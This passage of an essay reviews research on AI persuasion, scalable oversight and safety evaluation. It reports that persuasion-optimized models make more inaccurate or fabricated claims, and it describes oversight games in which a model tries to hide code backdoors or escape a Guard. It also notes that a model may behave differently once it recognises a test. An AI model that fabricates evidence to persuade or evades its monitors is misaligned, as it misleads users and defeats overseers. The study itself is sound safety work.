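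A reward model trained on real changes of opinion in 56,283 conversations predicted how much each reply would move the listener. The persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n sampling rather than reinforcement learning, so it did not train the persuading model.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
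|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3, not significant |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring to the listener | 0.4 |

On open models, using the reward model to select replies increased persuasiveness as much as a 29-fold increase in training compute. A small Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference. A later version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, despite being the same size. The difference came from OpenAI's later training, which shows that feedback can matter more than scale.

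Tailoring helped much less than many people feared, with no method gaining more than one point. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a larger effect from an experiment with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than human persuaders without it. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of using GPT-4. PsyPost (2026) reports on another study suggesting that targeting adds little and casting doubt on the value of interactive debate. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

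These experiments gave the models only an opinion score, a short explanation and, for some methods, nine demographic and political facts. A system with access to years of someone's messages might do better, but for now the evidence for large gains from tailoring is weak.

AI has nevertheless become more persuasive than human experts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople and with skilled, highly motivated persuaders in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. So noise did not keep AI at the human level, though these results don't show how far beyond it AI can go.

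Combining the most effective methods in the 2025 experiments could have moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimate was 26.5 points. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. But few people may want to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about politics outside a paid survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that there may be hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded.

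### What the reward for persuasion leaves out

A reward for changing minds does not measure accuracy. In the 2025 experiments, the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points on open models, and the newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. The most persuasive combinations made 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one on average. A listener could look up each claim, but that would take much longer than the conversation.

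The inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it did not become more persuasive. But this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak.

Training a model to persuade a simulated listener can teach it to make up evidence. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used GRPO to train small Qwen models to argue for conviction in historical London trials. A larger Qwen model played the juror, and the reward was mainly the rise in its stated probability of convicting. When the juror started at 10%, training increased the smaller model's average rise from 49 points to 86, out of a possible 90. Fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six,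 and the trained models became worse at recognizing their own fabrications.

Combining penalties for misleading strategies with guidance and a few honest examples gave the best compromise between persuasion and honesty. This works because another model can check each claim against a fixed list of evidence in the trial records, but most real arguments have no such list.

A simulated juror is also a verifier with systematic errors, and some of what the models learned may work only on language models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a policy trained on one simulated listener also worked on others not used in its training. Those listeners were language models too, so the result is weak evidence that the policy would work on people.

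Companies with millions of users could train on real reactions, but they see purchases, ratings and whether users come back, and rarely what users believe. Training on these signals would produce a model that sells or holds attention, and users would find this hard to notice. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* explains why influence is also hard to test for. It depends on the user and the setting and builds up over repeated conversations, so a test that looks only at a model's replies can't detect it.

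### Overseeing a stronger system

If people can't check the work themselves, weaker AI systems that they trust might check it for them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well this works by treating oversight as a game between two models. One plays the Guard and tries to catch the other, which plays Houdini and tries to escape detection. Each model gets a separate Elo rating for each role, and the usual Elo formula predicts which model wins.

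They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In their theory, skill at a game stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises with general ability, then levels off at a skill ceiling. They confirmed this with a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so once a model has discovered this, more general ability doesn't improve its play.

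The next table shows the estimated success of oversight when Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

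Debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose equally able models each win a game half the time, and both roles improve equally with general ability. A Guard 400 points weaker than the model it oversees then succeeds 9% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them creates two stages, each with a 200-point gap. Each stage succeeds 24% of the time, but both must succeed, which happens only 5.8% of the time.

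Adding stages helps if the game favors the Guard. If the Guard would have a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent, one stage succeeds 50% of the time and two stages succeed 58% of the time (0.76²). Developers would therefore do better to look for tasks where checking is much easier than cheating than to add layers of supervision. Formal proof is the extreme case, since a simple program can check any prover's work.

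Greater ability can favor either the overseer or the model being overseen. In Debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped Houdini more than the Guard, but only because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. They did not hide their backdoors better.

The percentages are not forecasts for real systems, because the models were playing roles, their backdoors were often obvious to people, and newer models are far more capable than the strongest ones of early 2025. Engels and colleagues offer the method as a first step toward measuring oversight in more realistic settings.

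### Is safety research harder to reward than capability research?

AI developers increasingly use AI to do AI research. If models improve fastest where rewards are clear, they may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. Researchers can often tell within days whether a change to a training method raises a benchmark score. Safety researchers want to know whether a model will behave well in rare or unforeseen situations, which is harder to measure.

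Testing cannot easily rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a model that handles a million tasks daily. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which might not be true of a model that can recognize a test.

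*Playing in the dark*, an essay on the effort to make AI go well, compares that effort to playing a single hand of poker, after which nobody can tell skill from luck. It also describes how analysts ran the Vietnam War by casualty counts and sortie rates, which improved while the United States was losing. Benchmarks for AI safety might mislead in the same way.

The poker comparison fits the final outcome for humanity better than it fits daily research, much of which gives clear feedback. For example, researchers can plant a backdoor in a program, or a hidden goal in a model, and count how often a method finds it. Barak and Edelman argue that protecting computer systems against attack is also safety work. Better programming models could help people write software with a formal proof of its security, which would also stop human attackers. On this view, safety and capability research don't have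 to compete. Developers also have commercial reasons to fix some safety problems, since customers don't want a programming model that cheats on its tests.

Barak and Edelman also point out that checking is usually easier than discovering. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, although it took humanity thousands of years to discover. People might also be able to follow a safety argument that only an AI could have devised. But if human approval becomes the reward, models may learn to write arguments that are convincing but not sound, as in the experiments on human feedback.

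The worry therefore applies to only part of safety research. Models can learn to find planted flaws, but these may differ from flaws that arise by accident, and no reward shows whether a model has found every flaw.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In October, the evaluation group METR published a review of this part of Anthropic's risk report. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as the models become more capable.

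METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
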